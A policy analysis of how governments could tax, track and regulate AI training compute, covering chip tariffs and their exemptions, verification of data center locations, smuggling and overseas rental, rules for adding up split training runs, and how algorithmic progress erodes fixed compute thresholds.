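The January tariff allows no drawback, because its main purpose is to collect money on chips bound for China. According to WSGR, a law firm, the new policy requires chips to be tested in the United States before they qualify for export to China. They therefore enter the country, incur the 25% tariff and leave again. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* describes this as a way around the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

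The tariff may have raised very little. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the tariff on all of those chips would have been $6.6 billion.

Refusing refunds on exported chips would achieve little for a tax meant to slow American AI, because Nvidia could ship chips to foreign customers straight from Asia without bringing them into the United States. But granting refunds would make fraud possible. A company that claimed to have exported 10,000 chips but kept them in an American data center would receive $75 million it wasn't owed. Officials would need each chip's serial number and evidence that it had arrived abroad.

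### The tariff's exemptions

Seven kinds of use within the United States are exempt: data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. The importer claims an exemption by entering a code on the customs form, and that code determines whether an H200 is taxed at 25% or not at all.

The data center exemption favours the largest users. It covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, enough for roughly 100,000 accelerators at about a kilowatt per chip. A frontier developer's new site would qualify, but a private hospital with one server of H200s wouldn't, and might not qualify for any other exemption.

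Several of the other exemptions would also help frontier developers. "Research and development" includes any systematic use of knowledge to produce useful services, which could describe nearly everything OpenAI does. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) puts the limit for the startup exemption at $1 billion in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion but sells nothing, would probably qualify. Removing the data center exemption might therefore just lead developers to claim a different one.

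Checking a claim takes much more work than counting chips. For most goods whose duty depends on their use, the US tariff schedule requires the importer to prove within three years that the goods were used that way. For a data center, the evidence might include an electricity contract for more than 100 megawatts, the serial numbers of the chips installed there and records showing that the chips stayed. A distributor may import servers before finding a buyer, so it may not know which tariff code applies. The proclamation let the Commerce Department decide whether to require certificates of use.

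In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the US almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, and attributes this to the data center exemption. A 25% tariff on all of them would have raised about $36 billion. Ending the exemption alone would raise far less, because the tariff's narrow bands leave out Nvidia's newer chips. To raise the full amount, the government would also have to widen the bands.

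The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimates that applying the 25% rate to data centers would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs, Stan reports. It also estimates that roughly $450 billion of planned capacity would be cancelled, delayed or built elsewhere. Cancellations and delays would help slow AI, while building the capacity elsewhere would do little to slow it, but the $450 billion figure doesn't show how much falls into each group.

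### Wider chip tariffs

The proclamation described a second phase of broader semiconductor tariffs, to follow the end of trade talks. In August 2026 Politico reported that officials were preparing tariffs that could cover data center servers, laptops and game consoles. According to the Free Press Journal's account of the plan, a company could import some chips duty-free, with the amount depending on how much manufacturing capacity it committed to build in the United States. Rates and import caps might also vary by country.

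A January agreement with Taiwan shows how such an allowance might work. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the tariff. Officials would have to check that construction was under way and count the company's imports. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) describes the relief as tied to verified expansion.

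This would make the tariff a poor way to slow AI. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced accelerators and is investing heavily in American plants, so many accelerators could be imported within its allowance.

Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has publicly said a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing. The administration doesn't appear to have imposed one by the end of November 2026. It announced separate tariffs on goods from more than a dozen countries, but Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that these again include broad exemptions for technology. The Commerce Department's review of the data center market was due on 1 July but was still unpublished in late August.

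### Finding the clusters

To enforce a threshold or a licence, officials must know where the large clusters are, who uses them and for what. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a facility could be before each method in eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements failed. They considered only technical feasibility, so a method that passes their test might still be politically or commercially unacceptable.

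Satellites can already find large data centers without anyone's cooperation. In the main test Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software examining satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that size. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

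This limit is close to a common legal threshold. Ten thousand H100s in real training would take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly longer than the longest run Epoch AI considers worthwhile. An ordinary site that could finish such a run in a reasonable time would therefore be just large enough for satellites to spot. At a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a site with about 1,000 H100s would be enough, and satellites would probably miss it. A developer could also spread a larger run across several small sites.

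The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. Electricity records help, but a steady demand of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified.

A chip registry would record who owns each chip. Epoch AI has used public information to trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. New chips would be easier to trace because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically feasible today to track every new accelerator from the fab to the data center, though no government does so. A chip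 tax could supply much of the registry's data if sellers had to list serial numbers and buyers on their tax returns.

### Checking locations and customers

A registry soon goes out of date unless someone can confirm where the chips are. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and its owner could delay the reply but not speed it up.

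The chip also needs a secret key, so that a different chip can't respond in its place. This method can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not which building it is in or what it is doing. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify the location of its chips. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, and in November 2026 lawmakers were considering adding parts of it to the annual defense bill.

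Cloud companies can tell officials who is using the chips. They can also use their billing records to work out the most training compute each customer could have used. But they may not know who controls the customer or what it is running.

Developers know both, and reports from them are the cheapest form of monitoring. California already relies on such reports. An inspector could check a report by repeating part of the training. The developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. The inspector would start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result closely matched the following copy. If 5% of the stretches were false, checking 60 at random would catch at least one more than 95% of the time.

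Such a check requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers have proposed ways to do the check without revealing those secrets, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider these methods finished. Repeating a declared run also wouldn't reveal an undeclared one on another cluster.

### Telling training from inference

An inspector may be able to learn something about what chips are doing without seeing the model. In pre-training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so electricity use and network traffic tend to rise and fall in a regular rhythm across the cluster. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and traffic follows customer demand. Meters on the power supply and network cables could pick up these differences.

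Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because it consists largely of generating answers. A developer could also disguise a training run with extra computation or traffic, though this would make the run more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether measurements from outside the chip could cover every case, so these methods aren't yet reliable enough to enforce a licence on their own.

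Physical inspection is the method most likely to work today. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that a government could reliably prevent violations by moving all accelerators into sites monitored by inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Their plan is technically convincing but extremely intrusive. If officials still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, they would have to either trust the developer or cut power to a cluster that might be serving millions of customers.

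### What the authority has to know

The table uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of importers is a rough guess, and the number of developers is the earlier estimate for California's law.

| Instrument | What the authority must know | When | From how many parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat chip tax | How many chips someone sold or imported, and their price or performance | At sale or import | A few chip designers and perhaps hundreds of importers |
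| Chip tax with exemptions | The same, plus what each exempt chip does | At import and for years afterwards | Thousands of owners |
| Progressive tax on training | The exact training compute of each taxable run | After each run | All developers above the exempt amount, and their cloud providers |
| Reporting duty | Whether a run will pass the threshold | Before the run or soon after it starts | About five to eight American developers, and their cloud providers |
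| Licence | The developer's plans and safeguards, and whether anyone is training without a licence | Before and during the run | The same developers, plus any site large enough for an illegal run |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and there are certainly more now. Most have nothing to do with frontier AI, but officials can't rule one out until they know what is inside it.

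The speed of detection matters as much as the number of parties. If an inspector discovers an unpaid tax bill two years late, the government can still collect the money with interest and penalties, but in that time the developer of an illegal model may already have used it, or someone may have stolen it.

### Smuggling

American export controls offer the best evidence of how people evade rules on AI hardware. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the smuggling trade.

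The same leak would do far less damage to a tax than to a ban. If 140,000 chips escaped a $7,500 tax, the government would lose about $1 billion and still collect tax on all the others. But 140,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months. Someone who gathered a large fraction of them in one cluster could defeat a worldwide ban on runs of that size, although the smuggled chips probably went to many different buyers.

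Smuggling would also pay less under a tax than under export controls. A Chinese company that can't legally buy a chip may offer well above the normal price for a smuggled one. An American company that could buy the chip legally would save at most the $7,500 tax and might lose Nvidia's warranty and support. A much higher tax would make smuggling more tempting.

The case of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows that a large buyer that looks legitimate can be harder to police than a small-scale smuggler. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer accused of helping provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for suspected smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had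 followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce placed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

A flat tax would work well in a case like this, because the government would collect it at the first sale and lose nothing if the buyer later passed the chips on. A tax with exemptions by use would be vulnerable, since a buyer could claim an exempt use and then resell the chips. The case also suggests a drawback of having very few taxpayers. Officials can audit Nvidia easily, but a company that size has the lawyers and political connections to resist them.

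### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also been able to use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting computing time abroad. A 2023 US rule stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries for Chinese companies but didn't expressly cover renting. Data centers with American chips then multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and some rented computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

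The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a US licence if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data center has already installed, if it later starts renting them to such a customer.

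Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 750 H100s. In nine months of training at realistic utilization, those chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The United States is therefore trying to monitor Chinese customers abroad at a smaller scale than any American law monitors domestic developers.

The rule depends heavily on customer checks. Data centers must find out whether embargoed companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers. If a data center withholds this information, the government presumes its supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a strong reason to insist on answers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exception for commercial recommender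 systems, so operators may also have to find out what their customers are running. Nobody knows yet how well these requirements will work.

The department may also have to defend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials previously advised that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware or software. A tax law could avoid this dispute by naming rented computing as a taxable service.

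Without such a provision, developers could legally avoid a chip tax by renting chips abroad, which would undermine the tax more than smuggling would. The November rule concerns Chinese and other embargoed customers, so an American developer could still rent chips in Malaysia. If those chips had never entered the United States, nobody would have paid the tax on them. The new rule does require a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting.

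To close this gap, Congress could tax American companies on the computing they buy or own overseas. Four days after Commerce released the rule, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. He gave no details. His stated aim was to keep computing power away from China rather than to slow AI, but a tax for either purpose would require much the same information. Officials would have to learn how many chips each company owned or rented overseas, which customs records wouldn't show. They could require American companies to report these numbers and check them against contracts and payments to foreign data centers. The Vanguard USA also reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, which could provide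 an independent check if Malaysia shared the data.

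## Splitting training across clusters, countries and stages

A compute threshold applies to a total, so the law has to define what counts toward it. Developers may train a single model in several data centers or countries, or in rounds months apart. They split training for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricity at one site. But if the law counted each piece separately, even a very large model could stay below the threshold.

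When a developer uses several clusters, the law has to count the total computation at all of them, including any abroad. The duty should fall on the developer, because the owner of each data center knows only its own share. When training happens in stages, the law also has to add the later stages to the first.

### One developer, two stages

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Each stage is below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it.

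Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The New York State Legislature adopted the same rule in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws also apply to a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A developer that planned from the start to cross it over two stages would therefore have duties during the first. Inspectors could look for evidence of such a plan in budgets and chip reservations.

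An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have missed this model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the bill counted later fine-tuning only if the starting model's training had already exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

The first stage alone is nine times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and an explanatory passage says this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (text or other material that AI produces for training). SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer in California might argue that the computation used to generate it doesn't count.

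The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will apply the AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Under the guidelines, further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this includes work done on the developer's behalf. A developer therefore couldn't leave out the second stage by hiring a contractor to do it.

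### When another company does the second stage

Now suppose company A uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the first stage and publishes the weights, and company B, which has no connection to A, uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning. The result seems to meet SB 53's definition of a frontier model, because the total includes the original run and so exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. On the most natural reading, neither company would be a frontier developer of this model.

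New York's law has the same gap, but its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B had planned the two stages together, New York could add up their compute. California's SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but has no express rule for combining their compute, so even two subsidiaries of one parent could dispute whether their stages should be counted together. California's legislature could easily fix this by extending the revenue rule to compute.

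In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. B used exactly a third, so it takes on none of them. If it had used slightly more, it would have all the duties for a model with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

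| Rule | One developer does both stages | Unrelated company B does the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Applies to the developer | Probably applies to neither company |
| RAISE Act | Applies to the developer | Probably applies to neither, unless they acted together |
| EU guidelines | Apply to the developer | Apply to A, but not to B |

If A has kept its training compute secret and B can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Freshfields. B's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nine times that limit.

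The one-third rule also gets weaker as training compute grows. A company that modified a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 could use nearly 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP without taking on a provider's duties in the EU. California would treat that company as a frontier developer based on that compute alone. The EU could also set a fixed limit, so that the duties apply at one-third of the original compute or at that limit, whichever is lower.

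Legislators have a good reason not to attribute a model's total training compute to everyone who modifies it. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. New York also excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

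Pistillo and Villalobos propose a compromise, which is to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They derive the figure from the scaling law L ≈ (C₀/C)^α, with α at about 0.15. Random variation in a model's average error is around 1%, so they look for a reduction of 2%, which is large enough to be a real improvement. That requires multiplying compute by

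0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or adding 14.4%, which they round up. B's second stage is 33% of the first, so it would count.

This is a reasonable way to tell ordinary fine-tuning from a disguised continuation of the original training, but it is a poor guide to danger, because post-training can greatly improve a particular skill with little effect on average error. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. The 15% allowance also makes more sense for outside companies than for the original developer, which already has records of every stage and can add up the compute.

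### Distillation and other reuse

A developer can also reuse what an earlier model learned without continuing to train its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can become nearly as capable as the teacher with much less computation. If the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student took 2 × 10²⁵, the student would be far below the American thresholds.

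Pistillo and Villalobos discuss four ways to get more ability from less training compute: fine-tuning, reuse, long inference and model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained weights to a trained model and continues training it.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | None estimated | Count it above 15% of the original compute |
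| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 90% | Cover every student of a covered teacher, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth |
| Long inference | About 99%, with 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The estimates for distillation vary widely. In one experiment the best student models matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, while another student used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. Several of the examples are small language models from before 2024, and some of the figures give the reduction in model size rather than in compute. A tenfold reduction in the threshold would therefore be far too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

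If a law covers student models distilled from covered teachers, regulators don't have to estimate how much distillation saved. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), took this approach. It applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's final training run cost more than $5 million. The student in the example would have qualified, since its training would use up about $12 million worth of chips. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause.

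The clause would have been hard to apply. It required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, without defining how similar. It also covered training on a larger model's output. So much text on the web now comes from AI that almost any new language model learns something from other models. A better clause might apply only when a developer deliberately generates or collects a teacher's output and uses more than a stated amount of it.

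The law also has to cover teacher models that developers never release. SB 53 does, because a developer's duties begin when it starts training a frontier model, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act may not, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer might claim that exclusion for a teacher model it keeps to itself.

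From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A plain sum of FLOP does well on both criteria, but adjusting it for distillation or expansion would make it hard to predict and verify, because the compute saved depends on the method and nobody knows it until the model is finished.

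### How far training over distant sites has come

Training across distant sites is difficult because the chips normally exchange results after every step. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes into a shared version. In the first experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and produced an equally good model.

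The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The chips spent 83% of the time computing when the sites were on three continents, compared with 96% when they were all in the United States. The rest of the time went mostly to communication.

By spring 2026, the largest such run with published details appears to have been Covenant-72B. Its participants trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. By the usual approximation, that took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and less than a two-hundredth of the American thresholds. It used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished some 16 months earlier. At that rate of growth, such runs would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029, but two runs are weak evidence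 for a forecast.

When sites combine their work less often, the model may also learn less from the same computation. Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that this loss grows with the number of separate copies of the model but shrinks as the model gets larger. Distance will therefore probably become less of an obstacle for large runs.

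The biggest companies are much further along in splitting training across sites, because they can connect their own data centers with fast private links. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was linking sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to train models together. A threshold applied to each cluster separately would therefore already be out of date for frontier models, even if no developer were trying to avoid it.

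Officials can calculate the total using either of two methods in the Commission's guidelines. The earlier calculation from chips, speed and time has to cover every site. The other method uses the model and the amount of data, so it gives the total wherever the training took place. For example, a model that applies a trillion weights to each of 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer's declared sites account for only 6 × 10²⁵, inspectors know that a third of the computation is unaccounted for.

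Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who can't rely on a developer's records have to monitor every combination of chips that could together exceed the threshold, including chips in separate buildings.

### Training in several countries

A state can count foreign computation if the finished model is used within its borders. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. If the developer in the example ran the first stage in Texas and the second in Canada, New York would count both once the developer offered the model in New York. The EU's rules also apply to foreign companies that put models on the European market.

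A law based on where a model is used can't stop a company from training and using it only abroad. Congress could require American companies to get a licence for foreign training runs too, but American officials would need the host country's permission to inspect them. Foreign companies would be even harder to regulate.

A treaty limit requires governments to share their records. If a developer split one model's training between two countries and used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each, neither government would see a breach of a 10²⁶ limit on its own territory. To detect the breach, the governments would have to identify each model in the same way and combine their totals.

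### The comparison with cash deposits

Banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch and $6,000 at another on the same day, and the bank knows about both, it must add them together and report $12,000. Splitting deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a crime even when the money comes from a legal source.

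An AI law could copy both parts, by adding related training together and penalising developers who divide it to avoid the threshold. The first part would work better than the second, because developers routinely train in stages and at several sites, so splitting a run is weak evidence of bad intent. Banking law has also had trouble distinguishing evasion from ordinary behaviour. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, because her regular deposits were below $10,000. It later returned the money.

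It is also much harder to choose a counting period for compute than for cash. A bank adds up cash over one business day, but a developer may resume training a model a year after the first run. A 12-month limit would leave out that first run, so the total has to include all training of the model, whenever it happens and whoever does it.

The comparison with bank deposits fails once someone copies a model. Thousands of people can download the same weights and start from the same 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas only one person can deposit a particular $6,000. A rule that simply added up all the compute behind a model would make each of them responsible for the whole original run. This is why the rules in California, New York and the EU depend on who did the training as well as how much compute it used.

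### Why a flat chip tax needs no adding up

A flat chip tax avoids these disputes because it is proportional to the chips. At the earlier figures, training with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses up the working lives of about 2,400 chips, and a 25% tax on them comes to $18 million. The first stage accounts for $13.5 million and the second for $4.5 million, whether one company runs both stages or two companies run one each.

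Training across distant sites would slightly raise the tax. If the chips spent 83% of the time computing instead of 96%, the developer would need 16% more chip time and would owe about $21 million. Distillation reduces the tax only in proportion to the computing it saves, but under a compute threshold rule the same saving could remove a developer's obligations entirely.

The progressive tax described earlier doesn't have this advantage, because splitting a run lowers the bill. It would need the same rules for adding up training compute as a threshold does.

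A developer can reduce a flat chip tax by buying chips in another country, just as it can by renting them there. If the developer did the second stage on chips it had bought and installed in Malaysia, it would avoid the $4.5 million in tax, but California would still count all 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

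## How better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken fixed rules

Even if the law counts every stage and site of a training run, the same number of FLOP yields a more capable model each year because developers find better training methods and prepare better data. A developer using 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold set in October 2023, can train a more capable model now than it could then.

Researchers describe the change with a quantity called effective compute:

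effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Efficiency is relative to the methods of a starting year. If that year is 2024, and the methods of 2026 need a ninth of the compute for the same result, their efficiency is 9. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 then has as much effective compute as a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP had in 2024.

A fixed compute threshold doesn't account for reductions in the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is barely above the EU's threshold and far below the American ones. If it falls sixfold a year, the capability takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, which is below all of them. At the earlier prices, that last run would use up $1.7 million worth of chips instead of $60 million.

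### How fast algorithms improve

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

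Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models and got a higher figure. They first placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, so they looked at families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Their formula is

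C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where C is capability, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The Llama families gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only three families of four models each. The fall is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone.

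MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures progress more directly by finding the first model to reach each level of a combined benchmark score and the later models that reached it with less compute. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold.

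Rohin Shah, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, called this method unreliable in the comments on the full post. He also suspected that the result depended on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, but withdrew that objection when removing them left the median unchanged. For one score level, Shah predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, though he thought the measure would overstate real progress because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

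Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer also worked on the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, including post-training. The table applies each central estimate to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | FLOP needed after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.8–6.3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
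| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2–200× | 2.5 × 10²³ |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI measures how quickly later developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. These developers can copy published methods and train on the stronger model's output. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so its progress may be slower. The catch-up rate matters more for a threshold meant to keep a dangerous capability under supervision, so threefold a year looks too low for that purpose.

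Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. The 2024 study implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the period's innovations in small training runs and surveyed research on others, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute. In their experiments, that advantage rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

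This finding is reassuring about very small developers. An H100 can perform about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If the threefold rate held at every scale, a single H100 could reach a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today in about eight years' time, or five at the sixfold rate. Barnett warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough for such a capability. Slower progress at small scales would postpone that. The finding is much less reassuring about a fall in the compute required from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, because both are very large runs. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate from experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they didn't test improvements in post-training.

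The rate also differs between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. Estimates from earlier models still described later ones well on four of six benchmarks, but the best scores in mathematics kept rising. A legislature therefore has no single reliable rate to write into law, least of all for an ability such as designing a virus, which general benchmarks don't measure.

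### What happens to a chip tax

A fixed tax per chip weakens over time because chips get faster and algorithms achieve more with the same amount of computation. Suppose chips get 1.4 times faster and algorithms three times more efficient each year. After two years, a new chip provides (1.4 × 3)² ≈ 18 times as much effective compute as a new chip did at the start. A tax of $7,500 per chip then comes to about $425 for the effective compute that one chip provided at the start.

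The assumption about chips is cautious. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts long-run growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use 1.65 for AI chip efficiency. At 1.65, the tax would fall to about one twenty-fifth.

A 25% ad valorem tax rises with the price of a chip, so it collects more than a fixed sum if faster chips sell for more. But the price of a given capability keeps falling, and the tax on it falls at the same rate. According to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of using a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, so customers would notice the tax even less.

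Congress could instead tax performance at 47 cents per TPP point, which would equal $7,500 on an H100. This would offset faster chips, but to offset better algorithms too, the charge per point would have to triple every year. The table shows each tax after two years, if a new chip still costs $30,000.

| Tax | Due on a new chip | Share of its price | Due on the effective compute of one original chip |
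| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7,500 per chip | $7,500 | 25% | $425 |
| 25% of the price | $7,500 | 25% | $425 |
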